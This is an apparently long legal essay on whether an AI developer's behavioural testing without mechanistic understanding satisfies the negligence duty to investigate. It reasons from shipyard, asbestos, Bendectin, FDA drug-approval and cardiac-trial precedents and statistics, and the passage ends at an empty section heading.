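# Whether Behavioural Testing Without Mechanistic Understanding Satisfies a Duty to Investigate

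## The question, and what negligence law asks of a developer

Companies that build large AI models check them before release mainly by behavioural (or "black-box") testing, in which they give a model chosen inputs and judge it by its outputs. A developer may run many thousands of these tests and find nothing serious, yet its engineers may be unable to explain how the model produces its answers. If the model later contributes to an injury, a court may have to decide whether the developer investigated the risks with reasonable care.

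Two kinds of evidence bear on that decision. Behavioural evidence is a record of what a system did under particular conditions. Mechanistic evidence concerns the internal process that produces the system's effects, and mechanistic understanding is the ability to explain that process in full. The distinction is older than AI. A shipyard, for example, can test a steel fitting by hanging a weight from it or by X-raying the metal.

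### Readable numbers, unexplained behaviour

Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a model is a mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. A simple function, such as y = 3x + 1, can be understood with school algebra. Programmers write the rules of conventional software themselves, whereas a neural network, the type of program behind current AI models, uses a vast array of numbers, called weights, that are set by a training process. The program turns each input into numbers, multiplies them through a long series of matrices and converts the result into output such as a sentence.

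The developer can print every weight and repeat every multiplication exactly, but reading the weights does not show an engineer which inputs will produce a dangerous answer. No weight has a label such as "refuse requests for poison". One behaviour usually depends on a great many weights acting together, and one weight contributes to many behaviours. Engineers also cannot try every input. Models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different prompts of only twenty tokens.

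White-box access is access to a system's internals, such as its source code or a model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes while handling an input). A developer has white-box access to its own model but may still have very little mechanistic understanding of it. Interpretability research tries to work out from the internals what a network is computing. So far it has explained parts of models' behaviour but has not produced a full account of any leading model.

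Developers therefore rely on behavioural tests. A company worried that its chatbot might encourage suicidal users can measure how often that happens, retrain the model and measure again. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail. Staged evaluation means testing in steps and widening the release only after the model passes each one, which works best while the developer can still withdraw the model. A company that serves a model through its own website can monitor and correct it, but one that publishes the weights permanently gives up that control. Even careful testing before release may miss things, since Ramakrishnan notes that the most effective ways of drawing out a model's abilities may become evident only afterwards.

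### Duty, breach, causation and damage

Negligence is a branch of tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. According to Ramakrishnan, it is currently the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. The claimant has to prove four elements, each on the balance of probabilities.

Duty is usually the easiest element to establish. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, or damage those people's property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) conclude in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this duty already covers the companies building the most capable models. Breach is the failure to take that care. Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is not too remote. Damage means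 harm that the law recognises, typically bodily injury or damage to property. Choi (2024) points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that risky conduct alone is not enough, so a developer that tests badly but causes no such harm is not liable in negligence.

The duty to investigate is the part of reasonable care that requires finding out about risks a reasonable inquiry would reveal. Most disputes about this duty will concern breach, and Ramakrishnan would treat a model's clear malfunction as evidence against the developer on that question. The claim can still fail on causation. A claimant who complains that a developer never studied the model's internals must also show that the study would have made a difference, and Choi expects some developers to answer that no additional safety measure could have prevented the injury. Foreseeability is also uncertain. Van der Merwe and colleagues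 describe it as a somewhat nebulous concept that courts can stretch according to what seems fair.

### The cost and the yield of an inquiry

The best-known test for breach comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeal about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand accepted that an attendant must be able to go ashore at times. But this one had been away for 21 hours, in a crowded wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges, and the court thought it fair to require someone aboard during working hours. Nobody put figures on the three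 variables, and the formula is still used mainly to structure arguments and seldom to calculate a result.

An investigation fits the formula a little awkwardly, because it prevents no harm by itself. It is useful only if there is something to find, the investigation would find it, and the developer would then act. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $50 million of expected harm if left in place and would cost $2 million to remove. A study that would catch the flaw half the time is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $48 million, or $240,000. Skipping the study looks careless if it would cost $100,000 and defensible if it would cost $1 million. For a study of a neural network's internals, the hardest figure to supply is how often the method would catch such a flaw, and without it nobody can say with confidence what the study was worth.

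Courts consider what a test would have revealed. In *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1998), a suit over silicone breast implants, the highest court of Massachusetts upheld a finding of negligence but agreed with the defendants that inadequate testing is not a separate ground of liability. It cited an earlier ruling that a failure to test is irrelevant unless the test would have produced useful information. But Bruce's *Avoiding product liability claims*, an article for practising lawyers, draws from a helicopter case a "sliding scale" on which more dangerous products require more testing.

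The case closest to the AI developer's position is the Third Circuit's *Sieracki v. Seas Shipping Co* (1945). Shipbuilders had fitted a ten-ton cargo boom to a new vessel and tested it by lifting twelve and a half tons. About eighteen months later, the shackle supporting the boom broke under a load of no more than 8.2 tons, and the falling gear injured a longshoreman. Forging had left a cavity inside the steel that no visual inspection would have revealed. The court held the builders negligent because they could and should have made "other and more searching tests" of such a critical part. It cleared the shipowner of negligence because a buyer need not dismantle a ship and test its parts.

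The trial judge's reasoning in *Sieracki v. Seas Shipping Co* (Pennsylvania district court, 1944) was narrower than a rule that makers must look inside, though Bruce sees in the case a wider judicial view that a simple "functional" test is inadequate. The judge accepted that an X-ray would have revealed the cavity but thought that this was "perhaps" more than the law should require. The finding rested on a simpler method, which was to hang the shackle beside others of the same shape, strike each one and listen for a different note. That is also behavioural testing. The judge called it a pure guess whether a heavier lifting test would have made the shackle fail. So the builders were at fault for stopping at a test that was poor at finding this kind of flaw, when forge shops already used a better one that didn't require anyone to explain how steel fractures.

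What a developer ought to have known is separate from what its staff knew. The court in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in the appropriate field, and treated them as knowing whatever reasonable testing before sale would have revealed. That rule was for failure-to-warn claims, but the Pennsylvania district court had already reasoned similarly about negligence when it assumed that a large shipbuilder had metal experts and suitable equipment.

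According to Choi, the law would expect a reasonable AI developer to know the field's common techniques, but not to incorporate cutting-edge research, especially where it is not well established in practice. Some of the largest AI companies employ interpretability researchers, so ignorance of interpretability methods is a weak excuse for them, but they can still argue that a method is too new to rely on. That defence weakens as the method becomes routine. Industry custom is relevant to reasonable care but not decisive, so the defence does not depend only on what competitors do.

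### Proof, inquiry and the decision to go ahead

Arguments about testing often run three questions together:

- Does the evidence prove the fact at issue, for instance that a model gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one conversation in a thousand?
- Was the inquiry reasonable, given its cost and what a competent person would have expected it to find?
- Was it reasonable to go ahead with the doubt that remained?

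The answers can differ. In the shackle case, the shackle was unsound, so the shipowner's evidence could not have proved it sound, yet the owner's inquiry was reasonable. *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* involved something like the reverse. An implant manufacturer tested a new silicone gel for toxicity, and the gel passed at seven and thirty days but failed at ninety. Nothing in the record indicated that the company repeated the ninety-day test, and it went on using the gel. Its research was thin in other ways, but this test did detect a problem, and the company failed to respond to it properly.

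Whether the decision to release a model can itself be negligent is contested. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for advanced AI, argues that some failures arise from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In such cases, a court could not identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, so the developer would not be negligent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be negligent. The precedents cited for this include a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's argument seems stronger on doctrine, though the precedents concern drugs and cricket balls, and courts have only begun to hear cases about general-purpose models. If Ramakrishnan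 is right, a developer cannot defend a release merely by showing that it ran every available test, because the uncertainty that remained after testing is also relevant to whether the release was negligent.

### What a clean run of tests can prove

For the simplest behavioural evidence, a run of tests with no failures, that doubt can be calculated. The statistical "rule of three" puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials with no failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

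If a developer runs 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand uses. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. A failure rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable when the failure is a wrong date, but not when it is encouraging a suicide. On a service that handles ten million conversations a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

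The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the tester draws them from actual use. Three thousand rewordings of thirty basic prompts may carry little more information than thirty trials, for which the limit is about 10%. Red-teaming deliberately breaks the second assumption, since attackers choose inputs far more hostile than the average user's. Finding no failures against skilled attackers can be more reassuring than finding none in the same number of ordinary conversations, but the formula does not measure by how much.

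Unrepresentative trials can also mislead without anyone intending it. The Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), an asbestos decision, describes a 1945 survey of insulation workers in US Navy shipyards. The researchers found only three cases of asbestosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and doctors usually cannot diagnose the disease until ten to twenty years after the first exposure. Examining more workers with equally short careers would have tightened the statistical limit without correcting the mistake. Knowing how the disease develops exposes the mistake, because the fibres stay in the lung and the tissue around them can go on changing for decades.

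## The Bendectin suits and proof of harm without a known mechanism

In the lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, nobody had the kind of knowledge that doctors had about asbestos. Scientists could not explain how any drug caused limb reduction defects, in which arms, legs, fingers or toes do not develop fully, and the courts had to decide what could take the place of an explanation. About 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States took Bendectin between 1957 and 1982, and some whose children had these defects sued the maker, Merrell Dow. Such defects occur in roughly one birth in a thousand, so about 17,500 of these pregnancies would have resulted in one even if Bendectin caused none.

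### Thirty human studies against animals, test tubes and chemistry

The suit that reached the Supreme Court began in 1984 and concerned two boys. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Official Transcript* of the argument, Jason Daubert was born without part of his right arm and three fingers on one hand, and Eric Schuller lacked a hand and had one leg shorter than the other. According to Schachtman Law's *The First Daubert Motion* (2026), written from the defence side, Merrell Dow asked for summary judgment in August 1989. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial on the ground that the other side has no evidence a jury could rely on.

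The company's main witness was Steven Lamm, a doctor and epidemiologist. As Justice Blackmun recorded in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993), Lamm had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that Bendectin caused malformations. The families did not dispute this. They answered with eight experts of their own, who relied on animal and test-tube experiments, on similarities between Bendectin's chemical structure and that of substances known to cause birth defects, and on new calculations from the published human data. None of these experts could trace what the drug did inside the womb, but the laboratory and chemical evidence did bear on how it might act. One of the experts, Stuart Newman, had spent over a decade studying how chemicals affect limb development.

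The trial judge ruled for the company. He held that, with so much human data available, an expert opinion based on anything else could not establish causation. He excluded the recalculations because nobody had published them or submitted them to peer review. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, applying a 1923 test that admitted only scientific techniques generally accepted in their field.

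In 1993 the Supreme Court discarded that test for federal trials without deciding whether Bendectin was harmful. Judges must now check that expert evidence is reliable (based on sound scientific method) and that it "fits" the disputed question. Blackmun gave the example that knowing the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a particular night was dark but not, on its own, whether somebody behaved irrationally that night.

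The case then returned to the Ninth Circuit, whose second decision appears in the Environmental Law Reporter as *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995). Judge Alex Kozinski accepted that scientists could not explain step by step how a mother's dose led to a child's stunted limb. He wrote that this was "not always fatal" to a claim, because statistics could be used to prove causation instead. If fifty people with nothing else in common eat at the same restaurant and get food poisoning that night, we can infer that the food was bad even when no dish is left to analyse.

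The families still lost. None of their experts had studied Bendectin's effect on limbs before lawyers hired them, and none had published on it. The court would have given most of them a chance to show that their methods were sound, but it concluded that this would not help, because they were prepared to say only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" limb defects. None of the statistical experts put the increase in risk high enough to make the drug the probable cause in these two children. John Davis Palmer, an internist with a doctorate in pharmacology, did testify that it was the cause. The court excluded his opinion because he never explained how he had ruled out other causes, and most birth defects have no known cause.

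The human studies had advantages here, whether or not epidemiology is generally better evidence than biology. They covered the right species, at the doses women actually took, and measured the outcome in dispute. An expert who argues from rat studies must show that the results apply to people, and they may not. Thalidomide, which caused a wave of limb defects around 1960, did far less damage in rats and mice than in humans. A resemblance in chemical structure is a good reason to study a drug, but researchers had already carried out more than thirty studies of Bendectin.

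Sample size also mattered because the defects are so rare. Among 1,000 exposed births, researchers should expect one limb defect at the ordinary rate and two if the drug doubles the risk. Even with a doubled risk, they would see one case or none about 41% of the time, so a reassuring result would mean very little. Among 10,000 exposed births, the expected figures are ten and twenty, and a doubled risk would produce ten cases or fewer only about 1% of the time. A large body of studies can therefore show that a doubling is very unlikely, though it cannot exclude an increase of a few per cent.

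In *Turpin v. Merrell Dow* (1992), the Sixth Circuit surveyed the reported Bendectin cases and found only one in which the courts had ultimately upheld a finding that the drug caused the injury. The verdict in that case was for $750,000.

### Mechanism as one consideration among several

Kozinski's treatment of mechanism was in line with what epidemiologists had thought for decades. In a 1965 lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill asked when an association between an exposure and a disease justifies the conclusion that one causes the other. He suggested nine things to consider:

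- **Strength:** how much more common the disease is among exposed people.
- **Consistency:** whether different researchers find the association in different places.
- **Specificity:** whether the exposure goes with one particular disease.
- **Temporality:** whether the exposure came first.
- **Biological gradient:** whether more exposure goes with more disease.
- **Plausibility:** whether a biological explanation makes sense.
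- **Coherence:** whether a causal reading conflicts with other facts about the disease.
- **Experiment:** whether removing the exposure reduces the disease.
- **Analogy:** whether similar exposures have similar effects.

Hill thought a plausible biological explanation helpful but said investigators cannot demand one, because what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. He did not make any of his nine considerations a strict requirement. In one of his main examples, smoking, the death rate from lung cancer was nine to ten times higher among cigarette smokers than among non-smokers. That gap was too wide to explain away, even though nobody could yet trace every step from smoke to tumour. The Bendectin families, by contrast, had some support for plausibility and analogy but almost none for strength or consistency.

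American tort law leaves similar room for judgment. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "Restatements" of the law that courts often follow but need not. Comment c to section 28 of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (proposed final draft, 2005; finished volume, 2010) separates general causation, whether a substance can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused this claimant's disease. According to the comment, knowledge of a biological mechanism is "occasionally" enough to prove general causation, but more often the proof comes from comparing groups of people or animals with different levels of exposure. It adds that no algorithm exists for applying Hill's factors and that reasonable scientists may disagree about the result. It also quotes the legal scholar Susan Poulter's observation that scientists know very little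 about how toxic substances cause cancer or birth defects but may know a good deal about whether they do.

Evidence of a mechanism is still useful under this approach. It can help to rule out other explanations for one person's illness. In limited circumstances, it can also help to excuse a claimant from proving general causation separately, for example when there is a good biological explanation and the reaction starts soon after exposure, stops when the exposure stops, and returns when it resumes.

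Federal judges also consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, whose fourth edition was released on 31 December 2025, according to the law firm Dechert. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that information about mechanism helps experts judge whether an association in a human population is causal, and that population data help them judge whether an effect seen in animals or cells extends to people. The manual's epidemiology chapter keeps much of its earlier text, according to Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026). In the third edition's *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) wrote that biological plausibility supports a causal conclusion but is not required for one. They noted that some findings that first looked implausible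 later turned out to be right.

### The doubling of risk

Population studies describe groups, whereas a court has to decide about one person. To get from the group to the person, courts use relative risk (RR), the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. If the exposure really does cause the difference, the share of exposed cases that it accounts for is

(RR − 1)/RR.

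If the disease rate among unexposed people is u, the rate among exposed people is RR × u. Exposed people would have developed the disease at rate u anyway, so the excess is (RR − 1) × u. Dividing this excess by the total rate among exposed people gives (RR − 1)/RR, the share of their cases attributable to the exposure. If a court knows nothing else about a claimant, it can treat that share as the probability that the exposure caused the claimant's disease.

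The table applies the formula to 100,000 exposed births, with the ordinary rate of limb defects at one in a thousand.

| Relative risk | Cases among exposed births | Cases expected anyway | Excess cases | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 67% |

A relative risk of exactly 2 falls just short of proof on the balance of probabilities, because it gives only an even chance that the drug caused a given defect. The Ninth Circuit therefore required the Bendectin families to show a rate of defects above two per thousand among exposed births. It added that a relative risk below two "actually tends to disprove legal causation", even if it suggests that the drug causes some defects.

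Courts generally accept that a reliable study showing that a drug more than doubles the risk is enough to put specific causation before a jury. The dispute is over whether to require a doubling. At a relative risk of 1.5, the drug in the table would have injured fifty children, and none of them could win on the statistics alone. At 1.9, the maker would still pay nothing, although its product caused 47% of the cases. At 3, it could have to compensate all 300 children, including 100 whom the drug did not injure. Kozinski conceded in a footnote that the test would produce unjust results. He answered that paying everyone who might have been affected would also be unfair, and that the choice belonged to the states, whose tort law the federal court had to apply.

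The calculation also treats every claimant as average. Suppose that an inherited condition, acting independently of the drug, accounts for 60 of the 100 background cases in the table's first row. If a genetic test rules out that condition for a child, the comparison group shrinks to the other 40 background cases and the 50 caused by the drug. The probability that the drug caused that child's injury is then about 56%, although the relative risk in the study is still 1.5. For reasons like this, the American Law Institute draft describes a doubling requirement as "usually inappropriate". An increase smaller than a doubling may be enough once other causes are excluded, and one larger than a doubling may not be enough if the claimant had a much lower dose than the people in the study. The Ninth Circuit accepted in principle that experts could combine a lower relative risk with other evidence,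 but found that the families' experts had not tried to do so.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object, on more technical grounds, that the formula counts only extra cases. A chemical might bring forward by ten years a cancer its victims would have developed anyway. By old age, exposed and unexposed people would have had equal numbers of cancers, and comparing those totals would give a relative risk of 1, even though the chemical had harmed every patient in the exposed group. To know whether an exposure adds cases or hastens them, researchers need some account of how the disease develops, so mechanism is relevant even to a statistical argument. This matters less for limb defects, which a child either has or doesn't have at birth. *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (Gold, Green and Sanders, 2016), a teaching module for law students, warns more generally that courts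 sometimes misuse group results to answer questions about individuals, which scientists do not ordinarily study.

### Claims that went ahead without large human studies

Ten years before the Ninth Circuit's second ruling, a farm worker's family had won with much less population evidence. According to Judge Mikva's opinion in *Ferebee v. Chevron Chemical Co* (1984), Richard Ferebee began spraying the weedkiller paraquat at a government research centre in 1977. He usually sprayed six or seven times a month and often got the diluted chemical on his skin. Once he walked for hours behind a tractor that drenched his head and bare arms. He became short of breath later in 1977 and died of pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 1982. Two of his doctors testified that paraquat was the cause. They relied on their own examinations and tests, and on medical studies which they said linked absorption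 through the skin to chronic lung disease.

The jury awarded $60,000 for inadequate warnings, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. The court reasoned that the law does not make injured people wait until a statistically significant number of others have suffered, or until scientists have had the time and money to finish sophisticated laboratory work. Schachtman Law's *The Recrudescence of Ferebee*, though sceptical of the decision, agrees that the link between paraquat and pulmonary fibrosis did not depend on epidemiological studies. Scientists already knew that paraquat was toxic when absorbed into the body. Chevron also had nothing like Merrell Dow's thirty published studies to set against the doctors' opinions.

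The argument in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products Group* (2011) relied more on mechanistic reasoning. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician who had worked with products containing benzene, developed acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a rare form of a disease that benzene was already known to cause. So few people develop this form that researchers could hardly tell a real increase from chance. The toxicologist Martyn Smith therefore argued from a combination of evidence. The different forms of the disease probably begin with damage to the same kind of blood-forming cell. Benzene's breakdown products damage chromosomes, and they also inhibit the same enzyme as certain cancer drugs that are known to cause this leukaemia.

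The trial judge excluded Smith's testimony, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, reversed that ruling. Schachtman Law calls the testimony "methodologically muddled" and objects to a toxicologist giving opinions on epidemiology. The First Circuit decided only that a jury could hear the argument on general causation. Milward lost in 2016 because he had no admissible expert evidence that benzene had caused his own illness.

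The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar gap in scientific evidence in 2017, in a French claim against the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur. A man had received three hepatitis B injections in 1998 and 1999 and developed symptoms of multiple sclerosis about a month after the last one. Medical research neither established nor ruled out a link. The court held that a national court could still find causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as a short interval between injection and illness, no personal or family history of the disease, and a significant number of similar reports. It did not allow a rule that a fixed list of such facts is always enough, and it did not find that the vaccine causes multiple sclerosis. It is easy to give such evidence too much weight, because when doctors vaccinate millions of people, some will fall ill within weeks by coincidence.

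The American Law Institute draft explains much of this variation. It notes that almost all courts are flexible about the form of proof, except where a substantial body of human studies tends to show that the substance does not cause the harm. Bendectin was the clearest example of that exception, and some scholars think judges have wrongly treated it as the normal case.

Natalia Brown takes up this criticism in *Aerotoxic Syndrome and the Future of Toxic Tort Law* (2026), which examines an illness that some flight crew attribute to engine oil leaking into cabin air. On most airliners, cabin air comes through the engines without a filter designed to remove such chemicals, so the route of exposure is fairly well understood. Population evidence is much harder to obtain because aircraft have no onboard detectors for the contaminants, crews do not report every incident, and the exposed workforce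 is small and varied. Regulators do not recognise the syndrome, and its cause remains in dispute.

According to Brown, courts often dismiss claims like these for lack of definitive human studies before anyone could have completed such studies. Some judges also require a doubling of risk, even when the available studies are preliminary or no one has studied the product. Brown would keep the ordinary burden of proof but let experts combine whatever epidemiology exists with toxicology, mechanism, exposure records and clinical findings. Brown acknowledges that this could make companies liable for harm they did not cause. Aerotoxic syndrome is disputed, so it cannot show that courts are rejecting valid claims. But even if it turns out not to exist, courts can still rule before the necessary studies could be completed, as the shipyard survey of asbestos workers illustrates.

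### Proof of harm and proof of a careful inquiry

These cases do not show that extensive behavioural testing without mechanistic understanding satisfies the duty to investigate. An AI developer might argue that it should, if courts accept population data without a mechanism. But the rule on mechanism helps injured people, who would otherwise have to prove something no scientist could explain. It does not excuse a manufacturer from investigating. The Daubert rulings did not address whether Merrell Dow had studied its drug carefully enough before selling it. The Ninth Circuit held that the company did not have to produce any evidence, because the families had the burden of proving causation. A careless manufacturer whose product happened to be harmless could win such a case without having investigated anything.

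Merrell Dow's data also came from women who had already taken the drug. A developer deciding whether to release a model has no such data. Its tests fall between the animal experiments and the birth records. Engineers test the real model rather than a substitute species, but they use prompts that they have chosen or collected, usually without real users who might act on the answers. Comparing what happens to users after release with what happens to similar people who did not use the model would be closer to the Bendectin studies. That comparison could still mislead, because people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day may have been lonelier than others to begin with. The developer may also replace the model before researchers have gathered enough data.

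The Bendectin decisions do help a developer against one argument a claimant's expert might make, that a model is dangerous because some pattern in its internals resembles a pattern in another model that caused harm. If the developer has a large and representative body of results from actual use, and these show no increase in harm, a court could reasonably prefer them to the expert's argument, much as the judges preferred birth records to chemical resemblance. Without such data, the dispute would be more like Milward's, and the expert's reasoning about internals might be among the best evidence available.

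A developer can also benefit from missing data, because a company that never collects information about harm to its users makes it harder for claimants to prove causation. Brown warns that strict causation rules reduce the incentive to do research that might settle a question. The duty to investigate gives companies a reason to do that research, but a claimant who complains of a missing study must still show that it would have revealed something useful, which can be difficult when nobody has done it.

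## Drugs approved without a known mechanism of action

American drug law makes it harder for a manufacturer to benefit from not doing research, because the company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. *Guarding the Gate to the Courthouse* (Finley, 1999) contrasts this with tort suits, in which the injured person bears the burden of scientific uncertainty. According to Finley, the maker of Bendectin had done little research into possible harms when it first marketed the drug, and the lawsuits helped to prompt the population studies that later counted in the company's favour.

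The FDA does not require a company to explain how its drug works. In 2013 it approved Diclegis, a morning-sickness pill with the same two active ingredients as the last version of Bendectin. The label lists the drug's mechanism of action as unknown.

### The substantial-evidence standard

Since 1938, companies have had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Congress added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had injured thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Since then, the FDA has had to refuse any new drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, according to a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw.

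The current statute, in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355*, defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including studies in patients, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. Under the regulation in CustomsMobile's *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, these studies are meant to separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. A typical trial does this by assigning patients at random to the drug or an identical-looking placebo and not telling patients or doctors who is taking which, a method that does not depend on understanding how the drug works.

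The FDA traditionally asked for two such trials. At the usual statistical threshold, an ineffective drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, and about 1 in 1,600 in two independent trials. The statute now also lets the agency accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence". Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then FDA leaders, argued that advances in biology had made "over-reliance on two trials" outdated. Their policy would give more weight to biological plausibility, among other things.

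The statute's separate test for safety is closer to a duty to investigate. The FDA must refuse a drug if the company's studies do not include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether it is safe. None of the grounds for refusal mentions an unknown mechanism, but "all methods" is broad enough to cover laboratory work on how a drug affects the body, where such work would help to reveal a danger. The FDA can also withdraw an approved drug because of tests by new methods, or by methods it did not consider reasonably applicable when it approved the drug, so a drug company cannot treat the methods available at approval as the permanent limit of its inquiry.

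The FDA's labelling rule (21 CFR 201.57) requires a prescription drug's label to summarise what is established about how the drug works in humans, or to state that this is unknown. The label for lithium, which psychiatrists have used for decades to treat bipolar disorder, describes its mechanism as a mood stabiliser as unknown. The label for the epilepsy drug levetiracetam also lists the precise mechanism as unknown, but it identifies a protein in nerve cells that the drug binds to and that may contribute to the effect. Such partial knowledge is common, and it resembles what interpretability researchers can currently provide about a neural network.

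### What each stage of testing can detect

A company normally tests a drug in animals before giving it to people. It then sends the results to the FDA, which has 30 days to object before a human trial can start. Human trials proceed in phases, and the company exposes more people only if the earlier results justify it.

The table applies the rule of three to typical numbers of people taking the drug.

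| Stage | People taking the drug | Main purpose | Upper limit if no cases appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 60 | Find tolerable doses and common, immediate harms | 1 in 20 |
| Phase 2 | 300 | Look for early signs of benefit and short-term side effects | 1 in 100 |
| Phase 3 | 3,000 | Measure benefit and compare harms with a control group | 1 in 1,000 |
| After approval | 300,000 | Find rare or delayed harms | 1 in 100,000 |

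The last row is optimistic because it assumes that someone checks every patient, but the FDA relies heavily on reports from doctors, companies and patients, and many side effects go unreported. The figures also leave out harms that take longer to appear than the trial lasts, the problem that undermined the survey of shipyard asbestos workers.

The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab had a dangerous side effect that was almost too rare for phase 3 trials to detect. The FDA approved the drug in November 2004. Three months later the makers suspended sales after learning that patients in the trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that is often fatal. Researchers then re-examined about 3,100 trial patients and confirmed three cases, or roughly one in a thousand. The FDA let the drug return in 2006 under restrictions. Knowing what causes PML later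 made the drug safer to use. The cause is a common virus, so doctors can test patients for antibodies to it and identify those at lower risk.

Doctors noticed three cases of PML because the disease is extremely rare in people with healthy immune systems. They would probably have attributed three extra heart attacks among 3,100 patients to chance. Researchers need a comparison group, often a large one, to detect that a drug has made a common event more frequent. The trial behind Diclegis's approval had 261 women, enough to show that the pill reduced nausea but far too few to show whether it caused limb defects. The FDA cited population studies of the same ingredients as evidence on the risk to the baby.

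### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors had what seemed like a good biological reason to give heart attack survivors the drugs encainide and flecainide. Many survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats can set off a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm, and survivors who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected them to prevent deaths.

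According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an earlier pilot study enrolled 500 patients to compare four drugs with a placebo, but was too small to determine whether the drugs affected deaths. With about 100 patients in each group, even a doubling of the death rate might have meant eight deaths instead of four, which could easily be chance.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saves lives. Its investigators first gave each patient one or more of three drugs and recorded the patient's heartbeat to see whether the extra beats declined. By the end of March 1989, they had recruited 2,309 patients, and a drug had reduced the extra beats in about three quarters of them. Only these patients entered the main trial, in which the investigators randomly assigned them to continue with the drug that had worked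 or to take a placebo.

The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms in 1989 because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final figures after an average of ten months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The relative risk of death was about 2.4. About 26 of the patients taking the drugs would have died at the placebo rate, so the drugs probably caused about 37 of the 63 deaths. Pratt and Moye report in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, were 3.6 times as common in the treated groups in the preliminary results. The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, but the investigators stopped that part early too, partly because of excess deaths in the first two weeks of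 treatment.

A doctor treating patients one at a time would have had little chance of discovering this. Among 25 such patients, a doctor should expect about one death over ten months without the drugs and two with them. Each patient's heart recording would have shown the treatment working.

The usual explanation is that both drugs slow the electrical signals that pass through heart muscle. In a heart damaged by a heart attack, this can let a signal circle back and set off the dangerous rhythm. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as expected, but this other effect mattered more. A developer that identifies and strengthens the part of a network responsible for refusing dangerous requests could make the same mistake if the change also affects behaviour that nobody has measured.

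CAST does not show that behavioural testing is reliable in general, because the FDA had also relied on behavioural evidence when it approved encainide and flecainide in the mid-1980s. That evidence showed that the drugs suppressed abnormal rhythms, which was the wrong outcome to measure. The inference from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths rested on a theory about the heart. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) makes this distinction in warning against using the drugs in these patients even though they may be effective at first in suppressing the arrhythmia. AI developers face a similar problem when they count how often a chatbot gives an approved answer to a suicidal user. The outcome that matters is harm to the user, and the count is informative only if it is closely connected to that outcome.

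### The "plausible mechanism" framework

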